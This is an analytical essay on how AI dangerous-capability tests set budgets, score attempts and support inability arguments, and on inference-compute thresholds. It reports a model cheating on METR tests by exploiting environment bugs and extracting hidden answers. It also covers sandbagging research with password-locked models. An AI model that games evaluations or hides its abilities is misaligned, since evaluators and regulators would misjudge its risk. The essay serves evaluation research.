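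Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of its runs, each of which costs $10 and takes eight hours, and the user can reliably recognise a success. Someone with $10 can pay for one run and has a 5% chance. Someone with $1,000 can pay for 100 runs, which gives a 99% chance of at least one success if the runs are independent. If they have only a week and must make the runs one at a time, they can complete 21, and their chance falls to 66%. The weights and scaffold are the same in all three cases.

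AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes actors by their money and time, their skill at elicitation, and whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers. An evaluator can imitate a limited budget by capping tokens, but it is harder to imitate a novice's inability to recognise a correct answer.

Basing the test on a given actor's resources makes it finite, and lets a developer set a small budget for threats involving lone novices and a large one for threats involving states. It also gives the developer a good deal of discretion, because assuming weak attackers will produce reassuring results. Goemans and colleagues concede that developers may not foresee everything downstream users could elicit. They suggest watching agent leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, and retesting released models when these appear.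 Falling prices are another reason to retest, since an actor with $1,000 can buy more runs each year.

### Cost per success

Irregular, AISI's partner in the first tests of large budgets, proposed a measure that turns success rates into money:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If ten attempts at $10 each produce two successes, the cost per success is $50. AISI describes this as the average amount someone can expect to spend to complete the task once, but a person with exactly that much money may still fail. In the example with a 5% success rate, the cost per success is $200, which pays for 20 runs and gives a 64% chance of at least one success.

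Cost per success depends on when the evaluator stops each run. Suppose that 12 out of 100 runs succeed within $5 each, 30 within $10 and 35 within $50. Counting every run at its full limit, the cost per success is $42 with a $5 limit, $33 with a $10 limit and $143 with a $50 limit. A very low limit stops runs before they can succeed, while with a high limit the evaluator pays for runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task. On their harder tasks, AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased.

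AISI suggests that evaluators look for the dip to estimate capability without overspending. This works well for estimating the cost of a typical success, but it is risky as a rule for safety tests. In the example, a $10 limit would miss the five later successes. If those five were all on the most dangerous task, the evaluator would record that the model couldn't do it, but an attacker who valued that task highly would pay more than $33.

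Small samples also make the figure unreliable. With two successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%, so the cost per success could be from about $18 to $400. The figure also leaves out the cost of checking the results and, for an attack on a live system, the consequences of being noticed.

### What the European code asks of testers

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art. These methods should minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, such as by sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The code says testers can adapt inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools,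 fine-tuning and prompts.

It then sets two minimum requirements. The developer's elicitation must match what relevant misuse actors could do, which is close to the standard Goemans and colleagues describe. It must also match how people will use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in planned products and, where the developer knows about them, in products built on similar models. The European Commission refers to this second requirement in its answers on how the AI Act applies to agents.

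The code also requires that testers have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It sets no minimum number of tokens or attempts, so two signatories could use very different budgets and both claim to comply.

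The missing number matters most where the code lets signatories treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the process, because this reduces their duties and removes the need for independent outside evaluators. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

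Suppose A is the reference model and B is the new one. At 2 million tokens, B scores 25% and A scores 30%, so B meets this condition. At 50 million tokens, B fails it by 25 points. The code has further conditions that could catch the problem. Developers must leave a safety margin for measurement error, and they can't use the exemption if they know of a difference between the models that could materially raise the risk. A developer that had seen B's whole curve would know of such a difference, but one that had tested only at 2 million tokens might not.

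### METR's guidance and AISI's protocol

METR (2024) published more detailed guidelines on how to do the work in March 2024. The aim is to measure what a model could do with plausible later improvements, without the tester having to build all of them first. The tester starts with basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

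METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability and a small fix would work across nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Testers should fix such failures even during the final test, or count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave them uncorrected in the final test. METR also notes that a fix for one sort of task can cause failures on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

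At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to try to get better performance from the model. METR's example protocol sets a token budget and a number of runs for each task, and adds a margin for improvements that the developer or someone who steals the weights might make after the test.

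METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Classifying failures also takes judgement, so METR recommends that a third party review the records of failed runs. It treats a drop in score after testers exclude or repeat runs as a sign of gaming.

AISI's protocol is mainly meant to make elicitation experiments comparable. Researchers following its checklist establish a starting condition, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test answers from leaking into training data. AISI also has its teams report techniques that failed, so others don't repeat them. If every team starts from a documented condition, a later team can tell whether a higher score came from a better scaffold or a larger budget.

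### What company frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety frameworks as of December 2025. Seven of the frameworks address capability elicitation: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's elicitation baseline is among the most specific. Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses the test tasks, using the most capable system settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. It aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract. It treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

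METR's comparison uses a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. That version required Anthropic to show that researchers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model even with resources scaled to those of realistic attackers. Google DeepMind says it tries to give models appropriate scaffolding. Meta considers the tools a particular threat actor might use, and may also consider money and access to compute, materials and laboratories. Microsoft's elicitation includes fine-tuning and setups with several agents.

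Most of these clauses call for matching a realistic attacker, but those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't specify how many tokens, attempts or dollars that requires. An outsider therefore can't tell from the framework whether a test at 2 million tokens was good enough. The company has to choose a budget for each test, and readers have to look for it in the report on the model.

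### What system cards report

Developers publish such reports, usually called system cards or model cards, when they release a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported about elicitation. The institute is a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices.

| Model | Attempts and budgets | Other elicitation reported |
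|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits on hacking tests; pass@5 on long virology questions | Tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only versions |
| GPT-5 | Pass@12 on hacking tests; several runs on self-improvement tests | Tools, scaffolds and helpful-only versions, not always matched to particular tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–50 attempts on hacking tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on machine-learning research | Tools, scaffolds, prompts over several turns |

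For Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of these methods.

Google's figures for machine-learning research are an example of useful reporting because they cover both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so a reader can see how the result changes when the same time goes into fewer, longer runs.

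Most of the other entries are harder to compare. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at each task scores 10% at pass@1, 41% at pass@5 and 72% at pass@12. Scoring methods can vary this much even within one company's report. The Future of Life Institute's earlier July 2025 comparison describes a developer that used pass@12 for hacking and often pass@1 for self-improvement. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, the developer used consensus@32, which takes the most common of 32 answers. If a model gets a question right only 10% of the time, consensus@32 will nearly always be wrong, because some wrong answer is more common. The same model could therefore look strong at hacking and weak at biology only because the two were scored differently.

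Each of these choices can be reasonable. An attacker can often try twelve programs, while a novice asking about biology may be unable to choose among 32 answers. But readers need to know which choices were made to interpret the scores. In March 2026, AISI called on evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and noted that some organisations did so but the practice wasn't yet consistent.

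### How the scoring rule changed one model's time horizon

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter when everything else stays the same. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found a higher cheating rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

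| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, though all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

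The best rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can complete a long software project, because extracting a hidden answer is weak evidence of that ability. But the rule may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly and chose a shortcut. For an evaluator interested in hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is evidence of a relevant skill. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

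METR still concluded that the model was unlikely to be far beyond the state of the art at software and research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The time horizon alone was not enough to support these conclusions, so METR also relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

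### The bias from picking the best result

Evaluators who want to avoid underestimating a model often try several scaffolds or settings and report the best score. This can overestimate the model, because the best score is usually partly due to luck.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whichever of five scaffolds it uses. Its score with any one scaffold will typically miss 50% by about 5 percentage points. The highest of the five scores will average about 56%. If an evaluator reports that score, the apparent six-point improvement is due to chance, and a second test with the winning scaffold would average 50%.

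Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, studied this effect in a different setting, where someone picks the best model for each question based on a few runs. If L models are equally good and each answers the question G times, they approximate the result as:

expected best average ≈ true average + σ × √(2 ln L / G)

where σ measures how much a single run varies. The formula overstates the bias when L is small (for the five scaffolds it gives 9 points instead of 6), but it shows what makes the bias larger or smaller. Comparing more models increases it slowly, and making four times as many runs halves it. When the models' results are correlated, the bias can shrink faster or more slowly than this.

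Fowler and colleagues tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten runs per question, and found that the bias inflated accuracy by up to 8.7% and estimated costs by up to 88%. For one correction, they measured how the best average falls as the number of runs grows and extended that curve. This works cleanly only with about 50 runs or more, so they used a more flexible curve for their ten runs. For the other, they fitted a statistical model of each question's difficulty and topic and of each language model's aptitude for that topic.

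A large gain remained after the correction. Choosing the best model for each question, at the same cost as the benchmark's top model, cut errors by 54% on average. Choosing among several runs as well cut errors by 82%, but this assumes a free, error-free judge. A score can therefore be too low if it comes from a single run of a single model, or too high if it is the best of several noisy scores.

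This bias comes from treating the best of several results as what the model would score next time. Pass@k doesn't have it if the evaluator uses the unbiased estimator. Under METR's guidelines, testers use the best-performing version of a model and scaffold, but they partly avoid the bias by separating practice tasks from test tasks. If they choose the scaffold on the practice tasks, luck in that choice doesn't carry over to the final score.

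*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance, and that for early warning they need to find the upper limit of what an agent can achieve with enough resources to get around incidental failures. A person may help the agent past a refusal or a broken server. A single verified success proves that the system can do the task with that help, but it doesn't give a success rate, so evaluators can't use it to calculate the cost per success.

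The bias also affects comparisons between companies' models. Suppose two models are equally good, but the developer of one tries 20 settings for its own model and two for its competitor's. With the same 100 tasks, the developer's model will appear to lead by about 6.5 points on average. A developer that reports each model's best score should also report how many settings it tried for each.

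## What must hold for a low test score to show low capability

Completing a dangerous task once, without outside help, shows that a model can do it. A failure shows much less, because the model may have run out of tokens, had a poor scaffold or deliberately underperformed. Even evaluators who publish their whole baseline need a further argument to conclude from a low score that the model lacks the ability.

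Other industries make arguments of this sort in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. An AI developer can make a kind of safety case called an inability argument, in which it claims that its model couldn't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first AI safety cases to rely on inability arguments, and developers to need other kinds of argument once their models cross capability thresholds.

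### The argument in six premises

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. It divides the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into scenarios, such as a person without technical training using the model to attack critical infrastructure. For each scenario, the developer chooses stand-in tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and sets a cutoff at the score of a more skilled attacker, such as an apprentice in cybersecurity. If the untrained person scores below that cutoff even with the model's help, the developer concludes that the scenario is of no concern. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence for it.

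The last step, from a score below the line to an ability below the capability threshold, depends on six premises:

1. The score had stopped rising as the model got more inference, or testers can extrapolate it with a known error.
2. No relevant actor can spend more or build a better scaffold than the testers did.
3. Methods that people find after release add less than the safety margin, or testers repeat the test soon enough.
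4. Cost remains a barrier to going far beyond the tested budget.
5. The model is not underperforming on the test.
6. The test tasks give the same feedback as the real ones.

A low test score shows low capability only if the test tasks resemble the real danger and the cutoff for a low score is in the right place. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues treat these as separate claims.

Some premises can make up for others. For example, it is enough that either more inference no longer helps or no relevant actor can afford more of it. But nothing makes up for a model that hides its ability. If an argument needed all six premises, and each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 53%. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities.

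### 1. The score had stopped rising

METR notes that if scores level off early as spending rises, the score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes. On AISI's hacking tasks, scores often don't level off within the tested range.

A time limit alone can produce a low score. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), AI agents write new tasks for another model and have to get the difficulty right. An agent using the model kimi-k3 scored 0.184 with the standard 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, starting from the same 24 original tasks. The extra time helped because the agent had to run the other model on a draft to find out how hard it was, then adjust it.

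A test with too few runs can also miss an ability. If a model fails a task in all of five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, the rate could still be about 3%, and an attacker with a 3% chance per run needs only about 100 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns of the same problem with pass@k, for which the usual estimate is zero at every k when no run succeeds, whatever the true rate.

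McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it solves the task in at least two runs, which excludes lucky successes. That rule makes sense for comparing generations of models, but in a safety test, one success in five runs is already a warning.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

Testers who can't follow a curve until it flattens can try to extrapolate it. AISI calls this an open question and is developing methods for it. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute lets a model solve harder tasks.

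The usual method for repeated sampling is to plot pass@k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this because the points on the line come from the same attempts, and because the curve may behave differently at large k than in the range testers can see. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they instead model how the chance of success varies across tasks. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the number of successes on each task.

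Kazdan and colleagues also give more attempts to the hardest tasks. A model with a 25% chance of solving a task on each attempt will almost certainly solve it within 1,000 attempts, as will a model with a 75% chance, so there is little point in measuring the difference. They checked their forecasts against results from 10,000 attempts per problem, and the forecasts were at least as accurate as those from earlier methods in every comparison.

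But any such forecast depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of a million tasks and solves half of them. It might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others. With ten attempts per task, it would solve 99.9% of the tasks in the first case but still 50% in the second. Testing another million tasks once each wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but repeating attempts at the same tasks would.

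Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If testers make n attempts at each task, the success counts determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, pass@k usually has a range of possible values given those counts, however many tasks the test contains.

Singh and Singh measured that range using the records Brown and colleagues published for *Large Language Monkeys*. The larger Llama-3 model solved about 16% of competitive programming problems within 16 attempts. The success counts from 16 attempts per problem were compatible with any success rate from 22.5% to 49.7% at 1,000 attempts, and the recorded rate was 28.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to almost nothing.

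On a set of mathematics problems, the same model's success rate at 1,000 attempts could be estimated from 16 attempts only as between 92% and 99.997%. The failure rate was therefore uncertain by a factor of over 2,600, but this would matter less for most capability thresholds because the success rate is high across the whole range.

These ranges also assume an unlimited supply of similar problems. For the 140 programming problems in the set, a deliberately simple method that guarantees 95% confidence typically gave a range of success rates from 10% to nearly 100%.

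Singh and Singh also tested forecasts that assume a beta distribution. Under one way of treating problems with no recorded success, the forecasts overstated the failure rate by 6% to 43% on three sets of results and understated it by a factor of at least 85 on the fourth. In a safety test, overstating failure is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

All of this concerns independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude agents that learn from feedback during a run, and forecasts for long runs are less developed. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models with 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. The shorter test could save a great deal of compute, but a tester can't tell from a ranking of two models whether either is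 below the capability threshold.

Extrapolating scores to larger token budgets can also mislead. *When Agents Slow Down* reports that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then declined. A straight line fitted to the early part of that curve would therefore underestimate later scores, and one fitted to the steepest part would overestimate them.

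*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents, with up to eight working in parallel for up to 72 hours. The formula could help a team divide its compute between more agents and more time. But it can't show whether the agents' performance will plateau, because it assumes that performance approaches 100% with unlimited agents or time.

If a score is still rising and no forecast is reliable, the test shows only that the model rarely or never succeeded within the tested budget.

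### 2. No relevant actor can do more than the testers

Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and pay for more compute than a lone novice could. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough when the scenario involves unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated attackers, they call for state-of-the-art elicitation, in which testers keep improving prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they know of nothing else likely to help much.

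Testers may not outspend attackers by much. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which almost anyone can afford. Testers also have to split their budget across many tasks, while an attacker can spend everything on one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that sharply rising compute costs were straining evaluators, and that some were getting far less time to study models before release.

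Testers also have to find a good scaffold before anyone else does. Suppose each outside group that works on a model has a 1% chance of building a scaffold that raises it above the threshold for dangerous capability. If 300 groups try independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and others can then copy the design. Real groups borrow from one another, so their chances aren't independent, but a developer's single team is still competing with many others. Goemans and colleagues note that several outside groups have built systems that help find software flaws automatically, and that a developer may not find the best scaffold before release.

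Asset gain makes this premise even harder to defend, because testers lack assets such as a state's collection of undisclosed software vulnerabilities. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues list fine-tuning on such data as a defeater and suggest setting a more conservative line to allow for it.

If some actors can get more out of the model than the testers can, the developer can still make a narrower claim. For instance, it might show that the model gives no serious help to criminals with $10,000, without making any claim about states.

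### 3. Later methods stay within the safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between what the tests found and the point at which the model would be dangerous. If later methods improve the model at a steady rate, the margin lasts for:

years = log(margin) / log(gain per year)

Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold margin in effective compute. If new scaffolds and other methods were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, that margin would last about 1.6 years. At a tenfold increase per year, it would last about nine months. Testing every six months would be often enough in both cases, if someone acts on the result in time.

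Progress doesn't have to be steady, though. Davidson and colleagues estimate that several techniques each have a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, and a single gain of that size would use up a sixfold margin at once. Goemans and colleagues describe recursive self-aggregation, which enabled a model with 4 billion parameters to perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Anyone who has a small open model can apply a technique like this without retraining the model.

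If someone publishes a better scaffold the day after a test, six months may pass before the next test begins. That test may take another month, going by the 20 business days in the European code, and the developer then needs time to strengthen its safeguards. If a margin wouldn't last that long, the developer can't count on retesting to catch the improvement in time.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. For AI, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues want the developer to monitor new techniques, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and have an emergency plan for taking the model offline quickly. They admit that harm might occur before monitoring catches it, that some people keep their improvements secret, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.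 If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model.

Running more attempts before release can't replace this monitoring. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k describes the current model and sets no upper limit on what it could do after further training. A model that fails 1,000 times might succeed after fine-tuning.

### 4. Cost remains a barrier

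Suppose testers find that a model could do something dangerous, but only in an attempt that costs $10 million. Few people could pay for that today, so the developer might treat the ability as out of reach. Whether it stays out of reach depends on how fast prices fall.

Epoch AI has estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 per year. Estimates from MIT's FutureTech group and researchers at Oxford show the cost per task falling far more slowly, or show no clear fall. The table applies Epoch AI's figure and two slower, illustrative rates to the $10 million attempt.

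| Price fall per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | $200,000 | $4,000 | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | $1 million | $100,000 | 3 years |
| 3 times | $3.3 million | $1.1 million | 6.3 years |

At the fastest rate, a wealthy criminal could afford the attempt within a year and an ordinary person within two. At the slowest rate, it would be several years before anyone other than well-funded groups could afford it.

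Estimates can differ partly because the price per token isn't the price per task. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses ten times as many on each task, the task costs the same as before. This premise depends on the cost of a whole attempt.

The figure of 50 also needs care because the price of a given level of performance often falls when a newer, more efficient model reaches that level. The older model that the testers examined may not have become nearly so cheap to run. A claim about that model depends on the costs of chips, electricity and serving software, while a claim about whether the public will soon have access to the ability depends more on the price of the cheapest model that has it.

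For some tasks, cost is hardly a barrier even now. AISI paid at most $60 for each run with a 50-million-token limit, so at the same prices a run a hundred times as long would cost at most about $6,000. AISI adds that more people will be able to afford larger budgets as token prices fall. A developer that relies on cost should therefore state the price at which its argument fails and regularly check current prices against it.

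### 5. The model is not underperforming

In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues thought that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but they still included the possibility in their template. Researchers study the problem by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether someone without the password can bring the ability back.

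In an early study of this kind, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a more robust way of hiding abilities. Prompting could still recover them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI researchers and colleagues had one team train models, some of which hid abilities, and a second team try to identify those models. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Prompting didn't reliably recover the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance. Fine-tuning also sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

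That ambiguity is only a limited problem for an inability argument, because testers mainly need to know what the model can do after fine-tuning, whether or not it was holding back before. These results therefore suggest that a low score is much stronger evidence of inability when it persists after careful fine-tuning than when it comes from prompting alone.

Researchers had trained these models to hide abilities, and a model that learned to hide them in some other way might respond differently. Fine-tuning also needs good demonstrations, which may not exist for a task that no tester can do. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues add that a model might be unable to learn from the testers' demonstrations but still succeed with its own strategy. They suggest checking whether the model's scores fit the trend for smaller models in its family, since a sudden departure would need an explanation.

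If a model hides its ability, a larger token budget may not reveal it. The score could then stay low as the budget grows, and testers would mistake this for the model's real plateau. Evidence that more inference doesn't help is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the model isn't hiding its ability.

### 6. The test gives the same feedback as the real task

A low score is misleading if the real task gives the model more useful feedback than the test does. The opposite mismatch is less of a problem, because a model that fails even when the test confirms each correct step will probably do no better against a real system that gives no such help.

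Feedback can greatly increase a model's score. On the coding tasks in *Interaction Scaling*, the model's success rate at 5,000 tokens was 93% with feedback and 73% with reasoning alone.

Telling models whether their answers are right can also change where scores level off as the token budget grows. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget added 15.5 points when models got this feedback and 8.3 points when they didn't. Without feedback, five of the six models reached a plateau within the tested range, but one of those five, Claude Opus 4, was still improving at the largest budget when it had feedback. A tester who saw only the results without feedback would conclude that this model had reached its limit.

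In hacking, testers can come close to real conditions by letting the model run its programs against a copy of the target.

Biological work is harder to imitate in a test. AISI thinks gains from more inference may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, but a person could still report laboratory results to the model over several months and ask what to change. Written questions can't measure how much that would help, so a score that stays flat with more inference is weak evidence about long projects.

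Experiments with human participants come closer, but Goemans, Buhl and colleagues warn that participants may lack real attackers' motivation and face different practical constraints. They write that an inability argument is less credible without good data from such experiments.

### What a compute threshold assumes

A regulator that exempts a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP makes a similar inference, from low training compute to low capability. For that model, the inference doesn't depend on three of the premises. Sandbagging can't change how much compute the developer used, there is no test whose feedback could affect the result, and the regulator can apply the rule without knowing whether the model's score has stopped rising.

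All three conditions also matter when the regulator sets the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler advise basing it on what finished systems can do, which regulators learn largely from tests. If those tests stopped too early, gave too little feedback or missed hidden abilities, the threshold will be too high for every model.

Forecasting works fairly well along the scale of training compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues could estimate their upper boundary of scores using about 20% of the full evaluation budget. But a regulator can't use either forecast to predict what happens when a user uses more compute at inference. The formula also leaves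 out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because their results varied too much, though a new ability may be starting to appear in those runs.

The other premises of a capability test also apply to a compute threshold. The regulator has to assume that no relevant actor can add too much capability through spending or scaffolds, that later methods will stay within the margin and that cost will remain a barrier. A compute threshold is a weaker safeguard against later methods, because testers who hear of a better scaffold can rerun their test and may get a different result, while a finished model's training compute stays the same. The regulator can then only hope that the margin is wide enough, lower the threshold for everyone or use evidence other than compute.

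## Whether thresholds on inference compute would work better

Extra inference can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute, so an obvious remedy is to count inference compute as well. A regulator would have to decide whether to count it per query, per task, per customer or across everything the model does after release.

### Limits per query

The company that serves a model can easily measure the tokens in each query (one request and its reply), because it already counts them to bill customers. Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four record token use for every request.

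A limit on compute per query would catch a model that reasons for a very long time before giving one answer. If a provider launched a mode that used 100 times as much reasoning per answer, the mode could cross the limit even though the weights hadn't changed. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Caparelli Piochi proposes a related rule, under which providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set per call to the model and keep logs that an auditor could check.

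But a long task consists of many queries. In the earlier example of a run with compaction, an agent used 50 million tokens over about 670 steps and never read more than about 130,000 at once, so a limit of 150,000 tokens per query would not have stopped it. Each step stands out even less when measured in FLOP. With caching, the provider processes only about 1,000 new tokens per step, which takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a model with 10^11 active parameters, about as much as a short chat. Repeated sampling also avoids the limit, because each attempt is a separate query.

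Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task and that aggregate inference compute can far exceed training compute. The second point is true of a popular product, but a single task of this size takes about a millionth of the training compute in the running example.

### Limits per task

A per-task limit would apply to the total tokens used in all calls that serve one goal. This total is more relevant to danger, since the model in the running example succeeded because it could use 50 million tokens on one attempt. The scaffold manages the run, so it can keep this count, but it often belongs to the user. In that case the provider sees only a stream of requests and has to guess which ones are part of the same task.

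It can also be hard to tell whether a system is one agent or many. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a system that combines models from several companies. A user could also divide a job into 100 parts, keep each one under the limit and save the results in a file between runs.

The limit would also cover a lot of harmless work. For example, Epoch AI allows 200 times as many tokens for its MirrorCode software tasks as the hacking run used.

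### Osogami's objections and his alternative

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) gives four reasons why thresholds on inference compute for AI agents wouldn't be enough. He is mainly worried about agents that plan over long periods and could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

- Scaling laws for inference are much less established than those for training. Researchers have studied only some ways of using inference compute, and the gains depend heavily on the task and the model.
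- Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about one another. If the agent searches partly at random, each extra copy raises the chance that one of them finds a harmful shortcut.
- It isn't always clear what counts as one run, because an agent can store its results and another agent can use them later.
- An agent that keeps learning blurs the line between inference and training. It might find a good sequence of steps through a long search, then fine-tune its model to produce the whole sequence at once. After that it needs little inference compute to do the same thing.

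More research could produce better scaling laws and give regulators a basis for choosing a threshold. The objections about parallel copies and stored results are harder to answer, because regulators would still have to decide whose compute to add together.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. The developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it can take in a row and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. Once experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator would allow sequences of T. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leave out private reasoning.

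Actions are easier to observe than total compute, but this limit also has trouble with separate agents. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance. The limit would do little against deliberate misuse. In the 670-step run, a limit of 100 actions would make the agent stop six times for a person's approval, and a hacker who wanted the attack to succeed would approve each time.

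### Limits per customer

A provider can add up the tokens that one account uses in a day or a month. This total would include tokens from long runs, repeated sampling and groups of agents, as long as they all use the same account.

Providers already limit how fast customers can use their models. According to Ansari, Anthropic's published limits in May 2026 ranged from 30,000 input tokens per minute in Tier 1 to up to 10 million in Tier 4. If every token in the 50-million-token run counted as input, the run would use about 28 hours of the Tier 1 allowance but only five minutes of the Tier 4 allowance.

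Providers use these limits for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity, and a customer with a high limit may be harmless. At the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid, 100 hacking runs would cost about $1,000. Many software companies could spend that much on ordinary work, so a legal limit low enough to catch a hacker on that budget would also catch many normal customers.

An attacker can also open several accounts or use several providers. If five providers each allowed a billion tokens a month, one person could use five billion without exceeding any provider's limit. To prevent this, the providers would have to verify who their customers are and share each customer's usage.

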